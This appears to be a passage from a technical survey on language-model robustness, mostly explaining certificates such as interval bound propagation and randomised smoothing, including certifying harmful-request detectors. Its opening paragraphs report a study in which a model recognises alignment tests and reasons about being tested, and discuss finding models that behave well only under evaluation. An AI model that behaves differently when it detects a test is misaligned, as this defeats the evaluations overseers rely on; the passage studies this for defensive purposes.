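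Ordinary models may already have the information they would need to behave differently during tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the records in every group of standard tests as tests, and wrongly identified 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The model explicitly reasoned that it might be in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of actual alignment tests, depending on the group, compared with 0.018% of cases in real use.

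A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it, and the study did not find a hidden trigger. But the study gives developers a reason to search with realistic inputs. In simulated conversations built from real ones, all three of its measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

Wu and Hilton propose another way to look for a model that behaves well only during tests. A developer would define a distribution of inputs that gives every possible real situation at least a tiny probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on it. The definition of "catastrophic" would have to exclude anything the model could do by accident. The developer would also have to estimate extremely small probabilities of complex behaviour in a large model. Existing methods still make sizeable errors on single tokens in four-layer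 models.

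## Proving that no allowed change flips the output

For some models and some kinds of change, a developer can replace the search with a *certificate*, a proof that no allowed version of a given input flips the output. There are usually too many allowed versions to check one at a time, so the developer calculates a range that must contain the model's score for every version, then checks whether every score in that range gives the right label.

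A simpler way to guarantee that no swap affects the output is to give a word and all its substitutes the same embedding. Jia and colleagues rejected this idea because substitutes have substitutes of their own. Following those links would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", and the model couldn't tell them apart.

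### A box around each word's substitutes

Jia and colleagues instead adapted *interval bound propagation*, a method from image recognition. It has three steps:

1. For each word, collect the embeddings of the word and its permitted substitutes. Record the lowest and highest value of each number in them. These limits form a box that contains every option for that word.
2. Carry the limits through the network layer by layer, calculating the lowest and highest value each unit could produce.
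3. Check the limits on the final score. If even the worst value gives the right label, no permitted version of the text can cause a flip.

Most layers calculate weighted sums. If input j lies between ℓⱼ and uⱼ and has weight wⱼ, and the unit adds a constant b, the lowest possible result is

$$\ell=\sum_{w_j>0}w_j\,\ell_j+\sum_{w_j<0}w_j\,u_j+b$$

Swapping ℓⱼ and uⱼ gives the highest value. For example, if p lies between 0 and 1 and q between 1 and 3, then 2p − q lies between −3 and 1. Many networks then replace negative values with zero, which would narrow this range to between 0 and 1. Jia and colleagues derived similar rules for the multiplications in recurrent networks and for attention.

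In the toy review, each word's embedding is just its score. The box for "film" runs from 0.1 to 0.2, the box for "superb" from 0.6 to 1.5, and the box for "slow" from −0.9 to −0.5. The lowest possible total is 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.2, so there is no certificate. Suppose training raises both substitutes for "superb" to at least 1.2 and leaves the other scores alone. The lowest total is then 0.1 + 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.4, and this one sum certifies all 12 versions.

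### Training for a certificate

Unlike an attack, which can miss the worst change, interval bounds give a loss U that is never lower than the true maximum over the allowed set. Jia and colleagues trained on a mixture of U and the ordinary loss L:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}(1-\kappa)\,L(x,y)+\kappa\,U(x,y)$$

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. Certified accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model gets right and has a certificate for. Training began with very small boxes and gradually enlarged them, because starting at full size lowered certified accuracy by 5 percentage points. The model also learned to rearrange its word vectors so that substitutes fitted into tighter boxes. Without that step, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2%.

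The table shows results for a convolutional network on 1,000 film reviews. The attack used a genetic algorithm.

| Training | Right after the attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, plus randomly altered copies | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews that a model gets right in every permitted version must lie between the two columns. Together, the search and the proof leave eight reviews undecided for the model trained on interval bounds and 349 for the model trained on random copies.

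Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. Once the model was trained, computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

Jia and colleagues did not compare their method with adversarial training, because running an attack at every training step would have been too slow. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, also from 2019, made that comparison for synonym and character changes. Checking every permitted version of the input revealed weaknesses in adversarially trained models, and models trained on interval bounds did best.

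### Why the bounds loosen in deep networks

The bounds are exact for the toy review because one of its 12 versions actually scores −0.2. With longer embeddings, a box can contain points that match no word. Suppose a word has the embedding (1, 0), its only substitute has (0, 1), and the model adds the two numbers and subtracts 0.5. Both words score 0.5, so the swap is harmless. But the box also contains (0, 0), which scores −0.5, so the method cannot certify that the swap is harmless.

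More layers make this worse, because the method treats related values as independent. If two units both copy an input that lies between 0 and 1, the difference between them is always zero, but the interval calculation allows anything from −1 to 1. The next layer starts from that inflated range. If every layer doubled the excess width, 12 layers would multiply it by 4,096. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and found them too loose to use. So failure to certify an input is weak evidence that an allowed change flips the output, especially in a deep network.

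*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains that interval bounds also can't handle insertions and deletions, because the method assumes an input of fixed length. Even replacements are a problem if an attacker may change any character to any other. The box at every position must then cover the whole alphabet, so together the boxes contain every possible text of that length.

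An alternative method limits how much a single edit can change the model's scores. If inserting, deleting or replacing one character can reduce the right label's lead over another label by at most G, then a lead of m survives at least m/G edits, rounded down. With a lead of 2.5 and G = 1, two edits can't flip the output. The calculation needs only one run of the model, but it works only for convolutional classifiers. On a news-topic test, the method certified 38.80% of articles against one character edit and 13.93% against two.

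### A vote over altered copies

*Randomised smoothing* makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. It doesn't need to examine the network's layers. In the toy example, 10 of the 12 versions score above zero, so a classifier that always took a vote over all 12 would label every version positive, including the two that the original scorer gets wrong.

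Real texts have too many versions for that, and two versions of a text usually produce different sets of copies. The proof therefore depends on how much the sets overlap. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, make copies by deleting each word with a fixed probability q. Suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability qʳ, the deletions remove all of them, and the remaining copy could equally have come from the original text. The attacker can therefore change at most a share 1 − qʳ of the votes. If the winning label has a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up has p₂, the winner stays ahead as long as

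$$q^{\,r}>1-\frac{p_1-p_2}{2}$$

With q = 0.9, p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.55. Since 0.9⁵ is 0.59 and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, the certificate covers any five replacements. The paper proves that this number, called the certified radius, is the same when the attacker can also insert and delete words.

Nobody can count the votes of every possible copy, so the method estimates the shares from a sample. The experiments used 1,000 copies to choose a label and another 4,000 to certify it with 95% confidence. If a developer certified 1,000 texts this way, about 50 of the certificates could rest on a misleading sample. The guarantee applies only if the developer deploys the classifier with the voting.

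On film reviews averaging 231 words, smoothing by deleting 90% of the words gave a median certified radius of two words. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 88.3%, compared with 93.5% for the same type of model without smoothing.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by deleting a larger share of each text the longer it was. The table shows how the minimum deletion rate affected the average certified radius (in words) and accuracy on unaltered texts.

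| Minimum deletion rate | Film reviews: accuracy | Radius | Spam detection: accuracy | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.6% | 0.34 | 98.2% | 0.53 |
| 70% | 91.3% | 1.01 | 98.0% | 1.61 |
| 90% | 88.0% | 2.86 | 97.7% | 6.25 |
| 95% | 85.3% | 4.26 | 97.7% | 11.58 |

Deleting more of the text increases the radius, but it lowers accuracy considerably on reviews and hardly at all on spam. The emails are about as long as the reviews on average, so length doesn't explain the difference. A spam email probably contains many signs that it is spam, while the verdict of a review may depend on a few words.

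A large radius also calls for caution. A certificate that covers any one edit guarantees that the label stays the same even after someone inserts "not" or replaces "superb" with "dreadful", and in a short review that label would often be wrong. The *AdaptDel* paper acknowledges that edit distance only approximates similarity of meaning. Synonym lists like those of Jia and colleagues preserve meaning better, but certificates based on them no longer hold once someone inserts a word.

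### Certificates for larger models

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to ChatGPT-3.5, using 1,000 copies of each input with synonyms swapped in. The average certified radius was 1.58 words for short film reviews, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for arithmetic word problems.

These certificates are weaker than they look. The proof multiplies the possible change in the votes by a "stability factor" between 0 and 1. A smaller factor gives a larger radius, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the value chosen. A language model also shortens each text to its most important words, and the radius applies to that shortened text, but an edit to the full text could change which words remain.

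Chen, Wei and colleagues certified models that label requests as harmful or safe in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025). For GPT-4o, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens on 50 harmful requests. Each certificate required a million altered copies of the request.

The result depends on a very low threshold for counting a request as harmful. In one version of the method, each token has a 10% chance of being masked, so if an attacker replaces two tokens, only 1% of copies hide both. If the detector flags 99.5% of the copies of the original request, the proof guarantees only that it will flag at least 0.5% after the attack. Chen and colleagues therefore counted a request as harmful if the detector flagged as few as about one copy in 22,000. When they recalculated some results with a threshold of 10%, the average radius fell to zero. They chose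 the low threshold by testing harmless prompts, but they caution that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the detector's false alarm rate.

Better proofs could not have raised the radius much for these requests. A request may be harmful only because it names both an action and a target. Two edits can remove both, and a correct detector should then change its label. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many edits each request could take before it might stop being harmful, and the average was 2.12.

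### Guarantees against random changes

Smoothing uses randomly changed copies of the input, but its guarantee covers every change within the radius, including any an attacker chooses. The 95% confidence level accounts only for uncertainty from sampling the votes. A weaker kind of certificate guarantees that most random changes will leave the answer correct, but it doesn't cover the worst change.

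Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied this weaker guarantee for changes in formatting, invisible characters, markup and typos. They found that such changes do more than scatter a model's scores around their original values. They also shift the average:

$$\text{shift}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[M(x+\delta)-M(x)\big]$$

M is one of the model's internal values or output scores, and δ is a random change. The correction uses a simple linear formula to estimate the shift that δ causes in M from pairs of clean and altered prompts, then subtracts it from the score. It requires access to the model's parameters, but it doesn't require correct answers or retraining the whole model.

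Suppose the right answer leads by 0.6 on the clean prompt. Random changes reduce the lead to 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a value is at least t from its average is at most the variance divided by t². The chance of losing the lead is therefore at most (0.15/0.2)², or 56%, which is too high to be useful. Adding back the missing 0.4 returns the average lead to 0.6 and lowers the limit to (0.15/0.6)², or about 6%.

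Zhou and colleagues certified an example when the limit was at most 10%. The next table shows the percentage of examples certified before and after the correction, and the relative change in accuracy on clean prompts. In all the tasks, the model did well on clean prompts but lost accuracy when the prompts changed.

| Model | Formatting: certified | Clean accuracy | Text changes: certified | Clean accuracy |
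|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9 → 17.4 | −4.9% | 20.7 → 29.5 | −16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9 → 36.4 | −3.7% | 8.8 → 13.5 | −12.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4 → 55.7 | −2.9% | 32.4 → 63.8 | −1.1% |

The correction worked well for Qwen. For Llama and Olmo, it certified few more examples under text changes and made the models much worse on clean prompts. The certificates were conservative, since accuracy on altered versions of the certified examples was close to 100%.

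The corrected model needs only one run per prompt, unlike smoothing, which makes it attractive for a service whose users make ordinary typing errors. But the certificate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying changes until one works.

### Answers without a single label

All these proofs apply to tasks where the model chooses from a short list of labels, such as positive or negative, or harmful or safe. Even the certificates of Zhou and colleagues apply to tasks where the first generated token is the answer. A summary or a piece of advice has no such label. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers, and many may be equally good.

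*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) separates two properties a developer might want to prove. *Stability* means that no token of the answer changes. *Validity* means that the answer never falls in a listed set of harmful outputs. Stability suits a chemical recipe, where 2.2 grams must not become 2.3. It is stricter than necessary for cleaning advice, which can safely begin with "To" instead of "You" as long as it doesn't recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

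Their certificates protect against corrupted training data, so they don't cover edits to a prompt. But certifying an answer token by token has the same difficulty in both cases. A proof about the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same, and a change to any of them can affect every later token. In one of their experiments, the stability certificates extended over eight tokens.

Chen and colleagues describe another possibility, having a judge label each complete answer safe or unsafe and then certifying that label by smoothing. This turns the problem back into classification, though they expect useful certificates to remain difficult to obtain in practice. The proof would also depend on the judge labeling answers correctly.
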